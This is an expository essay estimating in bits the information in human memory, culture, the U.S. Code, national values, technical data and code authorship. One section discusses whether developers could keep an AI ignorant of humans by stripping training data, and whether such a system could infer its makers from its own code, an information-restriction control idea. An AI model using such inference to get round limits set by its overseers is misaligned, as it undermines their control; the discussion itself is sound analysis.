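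### Predictable features and accidents of descent

An outsider might predict some of these features from general principles. Almost any animal needs to find food, avoid injury and learn from experience, and sexually reproducing animals need some way to choose or attract mates. The first stages of vision may also be predictable, since they are similar across species and the compressed digit networks developed filters like those scientists use to model them. Other features depend on what a species' ancestors happened to be like and to encounter. Rats have a useful inborn fear of the smell of foxes, but nobody could predict it without knowing that foxes exist and what they smell like. The burrows of deer mice show that even close relatives can inherit different solutions to similar problems. Much of what would help an outsider understand people probably also depends on their ancestors' particular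 history, such as which facial expressions go with which feelings, or that people laugh when something is funny.

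## How many bits describe cultures and institutions?

People learn a great deal from one another besides language, from table manners to contract law. Nobody has measured how many bits it would take to describe all of this for a whole society. But psychologists have measured how much individuals remember, and some institutions write down their rules.

### What one person takes in and keeps

The estimate that a person's memory holds about a billion bits comes from a 1986 paper by Thomas Landauer. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took tests minutes or days later. Many of these experiments also tested people who had never seen the material,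 to measure how many answers people could guess. Dividing the information retained by the study time gave very nearly two bits per second for every kind of material.

Landauer converted test scores into bits using a model of storage that Mollica and Piantadosi summarise. In this model, memory gives each picture a random code, and a new picture looks familiar if its code matches a stored one. The error rate therefore indicates how long the codes are. With 14-bit codes there are 16,384 possibilities, so someone who had stored 1,000 pictures would wrongly recognise about 6% of new ones. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item, and later studies of adults and young children gave estimates in the same range.

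At two bits per second, a person awake for 16 hours a day would store 2.9 billion bits in 70 years. Merkle gives the total as somewhat over a billion and considers it accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Landauer did not measure physical skills, such as riding a bicycle. The codes also only need to distinguish pictures, not describe what each one shows, so a full description of everything a person remembers might take far more than a billion bits. In *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, Hunter (1988) criticised Landauer's estimate. Landauer (1988) replied in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

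*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *Neuron*) estimates how fast information passes through human behaviour. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit for someone who knows the language, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar figure. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, or about 11.8 bits per second. Other tasks in the paper range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a typical order of magnitude and not a strict limit.

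Someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would receive

10 × 3.16 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or just under four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as the pace of a champion at memorising playing cards, but their own figure for that champion is 17.7 bits per second, which would give 56 billion bits.

These 30 billion bits are a rough upper limit on what a person takes in, whereas Landauer's billion is an estimate of what they remember. A typist may copy a whole manuscript accurately and remember hardly any of it the next day. The rate also covers only information that matters to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines it as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can eliminate per second, so it excludes details such as how hard the typist presses the keys.

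People may absorb much more without noticing, though Zheng and Meister doubt it. They give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Edges in natural scenes cover the full 180 degrees of orientation, but these kittens saw a range of only about 40. Even a perfect adjustment would require only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a fair reply, but two bits are enough only for a brain that already represents edges by their angle.

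Counting the brain's connections gives a much higher upper limit. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by five bits for the strength of each and get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than 10,000 times what they estimate a person could take in over a lifetime.

### From one person to a society

Eight billion people with a billion bits each would hold 8 × 10¹⁸ bits between them, but a description of humanity would not need nearly that many, because people know many of the same things. For two people with knowledge X and Y,

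H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y).

Suppose two English speakers each know 12.5 million bits of English and share 90% of it. Together they know 13.75 million bits, not 25 million. A third speaker would add even less if the first two, between them, already knew most of what the third knew.

In *The Cultural Part of Cognition* (1981), the anthropologist D'Andrade estimated cultural knowledge in chunks, which are symbols that a person can hold in short-term memory as single items. An earlier estimate was that speaking a language reasonably well, or playing chess at master level, takes about 50,000 chunks. D'Andrade guessed that a typical adult has several hundred thousand to several million chunks of cultural knowledge. Ten million would be too many, since a person would have to learn more than one every waking minute from birth to the age of twenty. Because people specialise, a whole society might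 know 100 to 10,000 times as much as one member, though even 10,000 is tiny compared with the population of a modern country.

If 50,000 chunks of language correspond to Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits, each chunk holds about 250 bits. An adult with 300,000 to three million chunks would then have 75 million to 750 million bits of cultural knowledge, which fits reasonably well with Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for memories of all kinds. A hundred times the lower figure is 7.5 billion bits. D'Andrade's upper limit for a society, ten billion chunks, comes to 2.5 trillion bits. D'Andrade called the original estimates "highly conjectural", and the conversion to bits adds more uncertainty.

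Some of this knowledge follows patterns that an outsider might predict. D'Andrade reports that the anthropologist Anthony Wallace compared kinship terms in societies ranging from bands of a few hundred people to nations of millions, and always found between 14 and 40 terms. Wallace attributed this to a limit of about six bits on how much people can discriminate at once. An outsider who knew this limit could predict roughly how many terms a society would have, but not which relatives would share one. In some societies, the word for "aunt" also covers a father's sister's daughter and granddaughter. There are about 5 × 10¹³ ways to sort 20 kinds of relative into groups, so specifying one of these ways takes up to 46 bits.

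### The compressed size of a legal code

Written rules are easier to measure because compressing the text gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity. The United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, is a good example because researchers have studied its wording in detail.

*A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* (Bommarito and Katz, 2010) found that the Code's sections averaged 468 words. If there are about 50,000 sections, the Code has about 23 million words, or 140 million characters at six per word, including the space. Stored at eight bits per character, it takes up 1.1 billion bits. At the one bit per character that Zheng and Meister use for ordinary English, it would take up 140 million bits.

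The lower figure assumes a very good predictor that already knows English. Adding 12.5 million bits for the language would barely change the total, but a human reader also uses knowledge of the world to guess the next word. On the other hand, legal drafting is unusually repetitive. *Simplify Your Law* (2021) describes an algorithm that finds duplicated phrases and stores each once. It compressed the tax title, one of the Code's main divisions, by roughly 30%, and the title on patriotic and national observances by almost 40%. These savings can't be subtracted in full from the 140 million bits, because a good predictor would already exploit much of the repetition.

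*A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs editions of the Code from 1926 to 2023. It reports that the vocabulary of a title of the Code grows roughly with the square root of the title's length, so a title that becomes four times as long has only about twice as many different words. The Code's normalised entropy, which measures how evenly it uses its vocabulary, has also declined, and Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a sign of standardisation. Part of the decline may occur because the measure divides by the logarithm of vocabulary size, which has grown. The measure also ignores word order, so it can't show how far the text would compress.

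Much of the Code depends on historical accident. Title 6 covered surety bonds, but after September 11, 2001, it became the title on domestic security. Title 34 covered the navy until 1956, then went unused until 2017, when it became the title on crime control. An outsider who guessed that a large society has rules about defence and crime could hardly guess this numbering.

The compressed size is an upper limit for the text of the Code, not for the institutions it governs. The text leaves out state laws, court decisions and the unwritten habits of officials. It also leaves out the meanings of its words, so a reasoner could reproduce every sentence about debt without knowing what it is to owe money. D'Andrade argued that people learn most of their culture without anyone spelling out the steps, and gave the example of a psychology experiment on the board game Gomoku. Undergraduates learned the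 rules and played many games against a computer program but won less than 20% of them, while the people who worked in the laboratory could all beat it. Knowing an institution's rules may likewise not be enough to prepare someone to work in it.

For other purposes, 140 million bits is far too many. A reasoner trying to learn roughly how American government works would not need the exact wording of every customs duty.

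### Two dimensions of national values

A rough description can capture much of how countries differ in their answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries on dozens of survey measures, in 1990 data from 43 societies. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from an emphasis on survival, including economic security and conformity, to an emphasis on self-expression, trust and tolerance. Countries' positions are stable, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between successive rounds of the survey.

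Dividing each dimension into 16 steps makes it possible to give a country's position in eight bits. But explaining half of the variation does not mean supplying half of the information. If countries' average answers to a question follow a normal distribution, and the two dimensions explain half of the variance, a country's position provides

½ log₂ (1 / (1 − 0.5)) = 0.5 bits

about its answer. Even if they explained 90%, the position would provide only 1.7 bits. By comparison, the share of people who say God is very important in their lives ranges from 3% to 98% across countries, and it takes about five bits to state such a share to within three percentage points.

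The share explained also depends on which questions researchers choose, and is more than 70% for ten selected indicators. Other researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. Li and Bond reanalysed some of the data in 2010 and found that a single dimension was more appropriate. Inglehart later found that one factor accounted for 81% of the variation between countries on key measures. Geert Hofstede's framework, which began with a survey of IBM employees, uses six dimensions. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) nevertheless claims that human belief systems "boil down to" the original two dimensions. That is an overstatement, because dimensions of difference between countries leave out everything the countries have in common and much of how they differ.

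Knowing someone's nationality also leaves a lot of uncertainty about that person's values, because national averages hide differences between individuals. Inglehart and Welzel argue that countries overlap surprisingly little, since most are at least one or two standard deviations from Italy, which lies at the centre of their map. But on a single dimension, two normal distributions overlap by 62% when they are one standard deviation apart and by 32% when they are two apart.

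An outsider might be able to guess some national positions without a survey. Rich countries rank high on both dimensions, and *Exploring the Unknown* used a theory of economic modernisation to predict where countries would fall in the 2005–2006 round. It warned that wars, leaders and other national events would make the predictions imprecise. Inglehart and Welzel also found that a country's religious history has a lasting effect on its values, even as the country becomes richer.

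### The estimates side by side

The figures below overlap, so adding them would count some information twice. For example, a person's memory includes their language, and much of a society's knowledge is in its members' memories. Most of the figures also depend on the reader already knowing a good deal about people, and the eight bits for national values depend on the reader having the survey questions.

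| What the bits describe | Bits | Type of estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, for a learner with a human mind | 0.8 million | Floor | Mollica and Piantadosi, ready-made concepts |
| English, for the same learner | 12.5 million (24.5 million with the formula corrected) | Best guess | Mollica and Piantadosi |
| English, for the same learner | 41 million (81 million corrected) | Ceiling | Mollica and Piantadosi |
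| Inborn psychology | 10 million to a few hundred million | Best guess | Functional DNA and limits on the speed of evolution |
| Everything in the genome | 6.2 billion | Ceiling | Two bits per base pair |
| One person's long-term memory | About 1 billion | Best guess | Landauer's memory tests |
| One person's intake over 100 years | 30 billion | Ceiling | Zheng and Meister, at 10 bits per second |
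| Text of the U.S. Code | 140 million | Best guess | One bit per character, assuming 50,000 sections |
| Text of the U.S. Code | 1.1 billion | Ceiling | Uncompressed text of the same length |
| Knowledge held by a whole society | 7.5 billion to 2.5 trillion | Best guess, very uncertain | D'Andrade, at 250 bits per chunk |
| A country's position on two dimensions of values | 8 | Floor, for a rough profile | 16 steps per dimension |

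## What do code, physics and engineering data say about people?

Technical data contain information about people through human language, conventions such as units of measurement, designs that fit the human body, and choices about what to measure or build. Suppose an outsider who understands mathematics and physics, but has never encountered a person or a human language, tries to interpret the data. Developers who wanted to keep the outsider ignorant about people could first delete comments and replace names with arbitrary labels.

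### Human language in code

Programmers write comments, which the computer ignores, to explain their code to one another. They also choose names for variables and functions, called identifiers, and write text for users, such as error messages. According to *Using the Uniqueness of Global Identifiers to Determine the Provenance* (2023), Deissenboeck and Pizka found that identifiers made up about 33% of the words and symbols and 72% of the characters in the source code of Eclipse, a programming tool. The share of comments varies more. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) reports that they exceed 40% of the visible characters in some high-quality projects.

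*From Academia to Software Development* (2019) describes a collection of more than 300 million distinct comments from active projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. If the comments averaged only five words each, they would total 1.5 billion words, about ten times the highest estimate of what a child hears by age 18.

Most of the human-language text in code is English. *The Stack* (2022), which introduced a 3.1-terabyte collection of code, checked the comments and built-in documentation in 10,000 Python files and classified 94% of the files as English. Other languages are becoming more common. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu, 2026) studied 62,500 GitHub projects and found that the non-English share of comments rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 11.9% in 2025. For text that programs handle as data, such as error messages,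 it rose from 3.2% to 9.6%, while identifiers stayed mostly English. GitHub's discussion threads also contain text unrelated to programming. In December 2020, a burst of Chinese spam advertising gambling groups helped push the threads' non-English share to 27.1%.

An outsider could learn a lot from code comments by working out what the accompanying code does. If "sort the list" keeps appearing next to code that sorts lists, the outsider can match the words to the operation. Shinyama and Arahori (2019), in *Analyzing Code Comments to Boost Program Comprehension*, analysed 2,000 projects and found signs that many English comments follow the same grammatical patterns across projects, which would make the matching easier. The outsider could probably learn words for numbers, order, time and failure this way, and a good deal of grammar. Words for things outside the computer would be harder to learn.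 From a payroll program, the outsider could learn that employees have managers and receive a monthly salary, but not what it is like to need the money.

Stripping would remove most of this. It deletes comments and renames identifiers, which then show only where the code refers to the same thing. But error messages have to stay unless developers are willing to change what the program does. Structure survives too. In the stripped payroll program, the outsider would find records arranged in a tree, each with a number that the program sends somewhere once a month. They probably couldn't tell whether the records described people or machines. Stripped code also keeps structural habits that can identify its author if labelled samples exist.

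### Units, alphabets and clocks

The speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second because of the units people chose. The metre was originally one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and the second was 1/86,400 of a day. The outsider could work out how long both units are from other entries in a physics table, such as the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. They might then guess that people chose units of a convenient size for themselves, which would be roughly right for the metre.

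Engineering formulas are more revealing because many of them include standard gravity, 9.80665 metres per second squared, and standard atmospheric pressure, 101,325 pascals. An outsider who found these numbers in designs for pumps and aircraft could infer that the makers live on the surface of a planet with that gravity and air pressure.

People also write numbers in base ten, while computers calculate in binary. Programs therefore contain routines that convert numbers to decimal digits before displaying them, and these routines remain after stripping. If the outsider had considered every base from 2 to 17 equally likely, learning that people use base ten would give them four bits. To infer from this that people have ten fingers, they would also need to know about hands.

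Character sets carry more information. ASCII, an early standard that assigns a number to each character, has 95 printable characters. Programs turn a capital letter into a small one by adding 32 to its number, but only for 26 characters, so even stripped code reveals an alphabet of 26 letters with two forms each. Unicode, the successor to ASCII, has more than 150,000 characters. Its data files give the writing direction of each script and, for thousands of Chinese characters, a pronunciation and a short English definition. Someone assembling a purely technical data set could easily include these files without noticing the definitions.

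The time zone database, which most computers and phones use, records how clocks have changed around the world. Some places move their clocks forward around March and back around October, and others do the reverse. The outsider could infer that the planet has two hemispheres with opposite seasons, and that its inhabitants prefer to be awake in daylight. In Morocco, some changes come about 11 days earlier each year because they follow Ramadan. An outsider who knew the Moon's period could recognise a cycle of 12 lunar months but would not learn that people were fasting. Samoa skipped the whole of 30 December 2011. The outsider would see the 24-hour jump but would not learn that Samoa wanted its working week to match those of Australia and New Zealand.

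These clock changes are all numbers, so they remain after stripping. Zone names such as "Europe/Paris" would disappear, but a companion file gives the coordinates of each named place, and those coordinates form a rough map of where people live.

### Designs that fit human senses and bodies

The MP3 format makes audio files smaller by discarding sounds that people are unlikely to hear. An encoder splits the sound into 576 narrow frequency ranges, estimates which sounds are too quiet to hear or masked by louder ones, and uses fewer bits to store them. A CD uses 1.4 million bits per second of music, while an MP3 file can use 128,000 and still sound similar to most listeners.

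The encoder contains the model of hearing, but even a decoder, which only plays the file, contains traces of it. One table in the decoder combines the 576 ranges into 22 groups. At the sampling rate of a CD, the lowest group covers about 150 hertz and the highest about 6,000, because human ears distinguish low frequencies more finely than high ones. There are about 2¹²⁷ ways to divide the ranges into 22 consecutive groups, so the table holds at most 127 bits, and probably far fewer about hearing, since the groups widen fairly smoothly. The outsider could infer roughly how finely the listener separates frequencies. Two audio channels would also be consistent with two ears. Stripping would not affect any of this, because the table contains no names.

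Colour standards rest on experiments from the 1920s in which 17 people adjusted a mixture of three coloured lights until it matched a test colour. Software that turns a colour image grey still uses numbers based on these experiments. A common formula is

brightness = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B,

where R, G and B are the intensities of red, green and blue light. The outsider could infer that the viewer probably has three types of colour receptor and that green light looks brightest. Physics tables contain similar information. One of the seven base units in the international system, the candela, measures brightness as people see it, and its definition uses a frequency close to the one at which the eye is most sensitive in daylight. Formulas for radiation dose include separate weights for more than a dozen human organs and tissues. Without the names, these are a list of numbers that add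 up to one.

The outsider could estimate the width of whatever presses the keys of a keyboard from an engineering drawing that shows them about 19 millimetres apart. A keyboard driver also records the order of the letters. On the original IBM PC, Q, W, E, R, T and Y had the codes 16 to 21. Specifying an arrangement of 26 letters takes up to log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits. The outsider could learn much more from these bits about people's history with typewriters than about their minds.

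### The choice of what to measure or build

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. The figure has now passed 425. An outsider who knew chemistry might suspect that someone was burning carbon on a vast scale, but would not know what the energy was for. The fact that someone took the measurements also suggests that they thought the gas was important.

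Software can reveal social facts in the same way. Anyone who recognised the mathematics of encryption could infer that its makers keep secrets, and digital signatures suggest that they worry about impostors. Such inferences survive stripping because they depend on what the program does, but they are vague. Picking one subject out of a million equally likely ones provides only about 20 bits, and some of those bits reflect what is easy to measure.

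By contrast, a bare list of particle masses reveals almost nothing about people. The Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles, has 12 particles with well-established masses, which take about 160 bits to write to four digits. Any civilisation that measured them would find the same ratios, such as a muon being about 207 times as heavy as an electron. Giving every mass as a multiple of the electron's removes the human units, and using binary removes base ten.

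A little information about the makers would remain in the precision of their measurements. Physicists know the electron's mass to better than one part in a billion, but the top quark's only to about two parts in a thousand. The outsider could use this to estimate how good the makers' instruments were. Rounding every mass to the same number of digits would hide much of this information too.

### Can a system learn about its makers from its own code?

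Even if developers removed every human topic from the training data, people would still have designed the system. In a 2010 online discussion, one participant described giving up on the idea of an AI with no knowledge of humans for this reason. Even in a simulated world nothing like ours, such an AI would have access to its source code or could at least observe its own behaviour. The program would presumably be huge and contain a lot of potential information about how intelligent people are and how they think. The participant didn't know how to use that information but couldn't rule out that the AI would. They added that if people were really smart, they could wake up alone in a room and infer how they evolved.

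Someone replied that the AI might not have access to its code. They said that assuming it would is like assuming a sufficiently intelligent brain in a vat could discover its own anatomy by introspection. They also questioned whether superintelligence means being able to extrapolate almost anything from a very narrow range of data.

The reply was right that a language model normally receives no copy of its code or weights, though it uses both to process text. Developers could reveal the code by including it in the training data or by letting the system read its own files.

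The program's size also limits how much information it can contain about people. A few hundred lines are enough to train a simple language model. A program with 600 lines of 40 characters takes up less than 200,000 bits, under 2% of the best guess for the information in an adult's knowledge of English. The weights may be much larger, but training computes them from the code, the data and some random numbers. By the data processing inequality, they contain no more information about people than those inputs do.

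However, the program relies on an operating system and numerical libraries, whose millions of lines of code would reveal much more about people. The program may also include a list of the text fragments that the model reads and writes. The list for OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 entries, many of them whole English words. Developers who wanted to keep English out of a system would have to replace the list.

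The person in the room is a poor comparison for a short training program because the person has a human body. The genome alone can hold 6.2 billion bits and is a product of evolution. The program holds far less evidence about the people who wrote it.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A strong reasoner can sometimes recover a lot from a few unexplained numbers, as a recent case shows. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations used in digital signatures. Each of the five main curves came with a seed, a 160-bit number that a hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure) turned into part of the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness.

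In October, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that Claude, the company's AI model, had found where the seeds came from. Antipov's *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (2026) reports that this took less than half an hour. Until then, the best lead was an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds were hashes of a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People had searched for the phrase without success.

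Claude instead guessed that the seeds came from a random-number generator in a 1990s library for the programming language C. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the steps. Claude noticed that in some related seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero, which had a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident. A C function called lrand48 would produce this pattern, because it outputs only the top 31 bits of a 48-bit internal state. The seeds of the five main curves preserved fewer bits of each output, so Claude used lattice reduction to recover the internal states. It then ran the generator backwards and found that the starting values were clock readings, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.

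Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing a separate version of the program. The program started the generator from the current time, took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejected candidates that gave unsuitable curves. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was candidate 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

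A 160-bit seed has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, but this procedure could have produced only a tiny fraction of them. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, or roughly 2²⁶, and each of the published seeds that Valsorda reproduced was among the first 8,192 (2¹³) candidates in its run. That leaves

2²⁶ × 2¹³ = 2³⁹

combinations, or about 550 billion. The chance that any of them would match an unrelated 160-bit number is about 2⁻¹²¹. Even if Claude had tried a million different procedures, the chance of a false match would have been only about 2⁻¹⁰¹. Valsorda estimates that the NSA would have had "barely 30 bits of freedom" to pick a seed with a hidden weakness, too few to target a small class of weak curves.

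The inference used several pieces of background knowledge:

- Programmers in the 1990s often used C and its standard random-number functions.
- lrand48 has a 48-bit state and updates it with specific constants.
- Programmers often start such generators from the clock, which on many systems counts seconds from 1970.
- The standard describes how to turn a seed into a curve and which curves to reject.
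- Lattice reduction can recover a generator's state from partial outputs.

All of this is in manuals, standards, library code and mathematics papers, so a system trained only on technical data might have succeeded too. But Claude also knew a great deal about people, so experiments that withhold particular facts from a model's training data are a more direct test.

If the story about the joke had been true, knowing English would have mattered much more. The phrase has 26 characters. At one bit per character, an English speaker would have about 2²⁶, or 67 million, comparably plausible phrases to try. Someone who knew only that the phrase was 26 characters long and used only letters and spaces would have 27²⁶, or about 2¹²⁴. No real computer could check that many, but an ideal inferrer could, and it would probably find only one match because 2¹²⁴ is much smaller than 2¹⁶⁰.

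The clock readings also reveal something about working habits. If the computer's clock was right, two of the six runs that Valsorda lists began on a weekend and two others began after nine in the evening, local time at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland. But that inference requires a calendar, a location and some idea of what a weekend is. Without them, an outsider would see the starting value for P-256 only as the number 871,696,354.

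The program passed over some candidates that seem to have been usable, and the reason is still unknown. Each of the six runs ended with a seed that went into a standard. Before those final seeds, the runs produced 15 other usable candidates, only four of which went into a standard. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug, but none fit well. The pattern of 15 choices contains at most 15 bits, so an explanation with more than 15 bits of adjustable detail could fit it whether or not it was true.

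## How well does code identify the person who wrote it?

Programmers have habits, such as nesting one loop inside another where a colleague would write a separate function. Many of these habits remain visible after someone deletes the comments and renames the variables. Code stylometry uses them to identify who wrote a program. One system picked the right person out of 1,600 more than 90% of the time, but it had been trained on other programs labeled with the name of each candidate.

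### Syntax trees and random forests

*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) used programs from Google Code Jam, an annual contest in which everyone gets the same problems. In an ordinary project, one programmer might write the network code and another the user interface, and a classifier could tell them apart by subject without learning anything about style.

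Each contestant supplied nine solutions, which averaged 70 lines. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues turned every solution into a long list of numbers, called features. Some features described words and layout, such as how often "while" appeared or whether indented lines began with tabs. Others came from the program's abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together. For the instruction "if x is negative, return 0", the tree has a node for "if" with two branches, one for the condition and one for the return. Changing the spacing or comments does not change the tree. The features recorded which kinds of node a programmer used, how deep they were in the tree and which kinds were directly connected. The connected pairs alone usually identified programmers about as well as the full set of features.

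For 250 programmers this produced about 120,000 features, most of them useless. The researchers calculated each feature's information gain, which is its mutual information with the author, and kept the 928 features that scored above zero. Of these, 44% described syntax, 1% described layout, and the rest described words and other surface details.

The classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees. A decision tree sorts programs through a series of tests, such as whether "while" appears more than a certain number of times. Each tree learned from a different random sample of the programs and could use only a few random features for each test, so the trees tended to make different mistakes. The forest's answer was the programmer picked by the most trees. The researchers trained the forest on eight solutions per person and tested it on the ninth, which solved a problem that was not in the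 training data.

Among 250 people who had all solved the same nine problems, the random forest identified the author correctly 95% of the time. Among 250 people from different years, it was right 98% of the time, perhaps because they had solved different problems and the subject matter gave extra clues. For 1,600 people, where random guessing would be right 0.06% of the time, the paper gives the accuracy as 94% in one place and 92.83% in another.

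Coding style also seems fairly stable over time. A random forest trained on 25 contestants' programs from 2012 correctly attributed 96% of their programs from 2014. People were easier to identify from their solutions to harder problems. Among 62 people who had solved 14 problems, accuracy was 96% on the easier seven and 99% on the harder seven.

Removing comments and names from a data set of code would not hide who wrote it. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran 20 people's programs through a commercial tool that scrambles names and comments and removes spaces, accuracy in identifying the programmer fell only from 100% to 99%. A more drastic tool, which rewrites each function as instructions for a small interpreter, reduced accuracy from 96% to 67% for another 20 people and made the programs nine times slower.

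### Style in compiled programs

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. It discards comments and layout, and it may rearrange the program to make it faster. Aylin Caliskan, who led the 2015 study, tested whether style survives compilation. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) used disassemblers to list the processor's instructions and a decompiler to reconstruct something like the source code. The reconstruction is clumsy, with about 900 lines for a 70-line original.

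The researchers started with 705,000 features from the code of 100 programmers and narrowed them down to 53. The same 53 features also identified a different group of 100 programmers with 96% accuracy, which suggests that they didn't fit the first group just by luck, despite being chosen from so many. With 600 programmers, accuracy was 83%.

The strongest compiler optimisation lowered the accuracy of identifying who wrote a program, among 100 people, from 96% to 89%. Removing the symbol table, which preserves the names of functions and variables, lowered it to about 72%. With one labelled program per person instead of eight, accuracy was 65%. It was also 65% for code from GitHub, with only 50 candidates. Code there is messier than contest code because people reuse other people's work.

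### Converting accuracy into bits

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether 96% among 100 people reveals more than 83% among 600. Fano's inequality allows a comparison by giving the minimum information a classifier needs to achieve a given error rate.

Suppose there are M equally likely authors and the classifier is wrong with probability e. Someone who hears its guess needs two more pieces of information to be sure of the author. One is whether the guess is right, which takes at most

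h(e) = e log₂ (1/e) + (1 − e) log₂ (1/(1 − e))

bits on average. The other, needed only when the guess is wrong, is which of the remaining M − 1 people wrote the program. That takes at most log₂ (M − 1) bits. Subtracting both from the original uncertainty gives

I ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂ (M − 1).

Here I is the mutual information between the author and the program, given the labelled samples. The guess is computed from the program and those samples, so by the data processing inequality the program must provide at least as many bits about the author as the guess does.

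For 1,600 authors and 94% accuracy, the three terms are 10.64, 0.33 and 0.64, so the program provides at least 9.7 of the 10.6 bits needed to name its author. The lower accuracy of 92.83% would make this 9.5 bits. The same calculation for the other experiments gives:

| Programs | Candidates | Accuracy | Bits about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, contest | 250 | 98% | At least 7.7 of 8.0 |
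| Source code, contest | 1,600 | 94% | At least 9.7 of 10.6 |
| Compiled, contest | 100 | 96% | At least 6.1 of 6.6 |
| Compiled, strongest optimisation | 100 | 89% | At least 5.4 of 6.6 |
| Compiled, no symbol table | 100 | 72% | At least 3.9 of 6.6 |
| Compiled, one labelled sample each | 100 | 65% | At least 3.4 of 6.6 |
| Compiled, contest | 600 | 83% | At least 7.0 of 9.2 |
| Compiled, GitHub | 50 | 65% | About 2.7 of 5.6 |

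The compiled programs of the 600 people therefore revealed more about who wrote them than those of the 100 people did, even though the accuracy was lower. The GitHub figure is approximate because some people had more files than others, so they were not all equally likely to have written a given file.

The number of candidates in an experiment limits how many bits of identifying information it can find in code, so experiments with more candidates are more informative. The largest result cited in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) is 92.3% accuracy among 8,903 programmers, which implies that the code provided at least 11.7 of the 13.1 bits needed to identify one of them with certainty. Identifying one person among eight billion would take about 33 bits.

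### Accuracy outside the contest

Research on identifying programmers from their code relies heavily on contest entries. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) surveys 47 studies, 25 of which used code from the Google Code Jam contest. Most of the 47 were about identifying which member of a known group had written a program. Only two were solely about verification, which means checking whether a particular person wrote it. Hardly any considered programs with several authors, although most professional software has them.

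In *Source Code Stylometry and Authorship Attribution for Open Source*, Watson (2019) attempted a partial replication of the result for 250 contestants. Watson measured success by the F1 score, which combines how many of a person's programs the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that person, and has a maximum of 1. Watson got 0.71, against 0.98 in the original study, and 0.88 after adding all the other programs available from the most prolific 250 contestants. To save time and memory, Watson used simpler syntax trees that left out everything inside individual statements, so the lower score does not refute the original result. But it suggests that the result depends heavily on fine details of syntax and on the amount of data.

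Watson then tested the classifier on open-source projects. It attributed about 75% of functions correctly when the training and test code came from the same project. When Watson instead trained it on the contributors' other projects and tested it on one excluded from training, accuracy was 35% for Bitcoin (six candidates), 22% for Ethereum (five), and 21% for the game engine TrinityCore (seven).

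Watson compares these figures with random guessing, which would score between 14% and 20%. Always naming the person with the most training code is a tougher baseline. By Watson's counts, it would have scored 39% for Bitcoin, 22% for Ethereum and 38% for TrinityCore. The classifier did not beat this baseline on any of the three projects.

Watson blames the "genre problem". A program that could tell H. G. Wells from Agatha Christie might only have learned to tell science fiction from mysteries, and would probably attribute Isaac Asimov's novels to Wells. Similarly, the Bitcoin contributor whom the classifier recognised best worked mainly on the graphical interface, so the classifier may have learned to recognise interface code. Watson suspects that other researchers' high scores have the same cause. This explanation is plausible for GitHub code, but it doesn't easily account for the 95% accuracy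 among contestants who had all solved the same problems.

Language models have since improved on the older methods, but the difficulty remains. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven of them to recognise authors. Their average accuracy was 96% on five standard collections of contest and GitHub code. A new collection from LeetCode, a site for practising short programming problems, had 198 authors, several programming languages and many short programs. Average accuracy on it was 67%, and the best model reached 74%. That model identified the author of half of the programs with 50 tokens (words, symbols or fragments of them) or fewer, and of 82% of those with 501 to 1,000.

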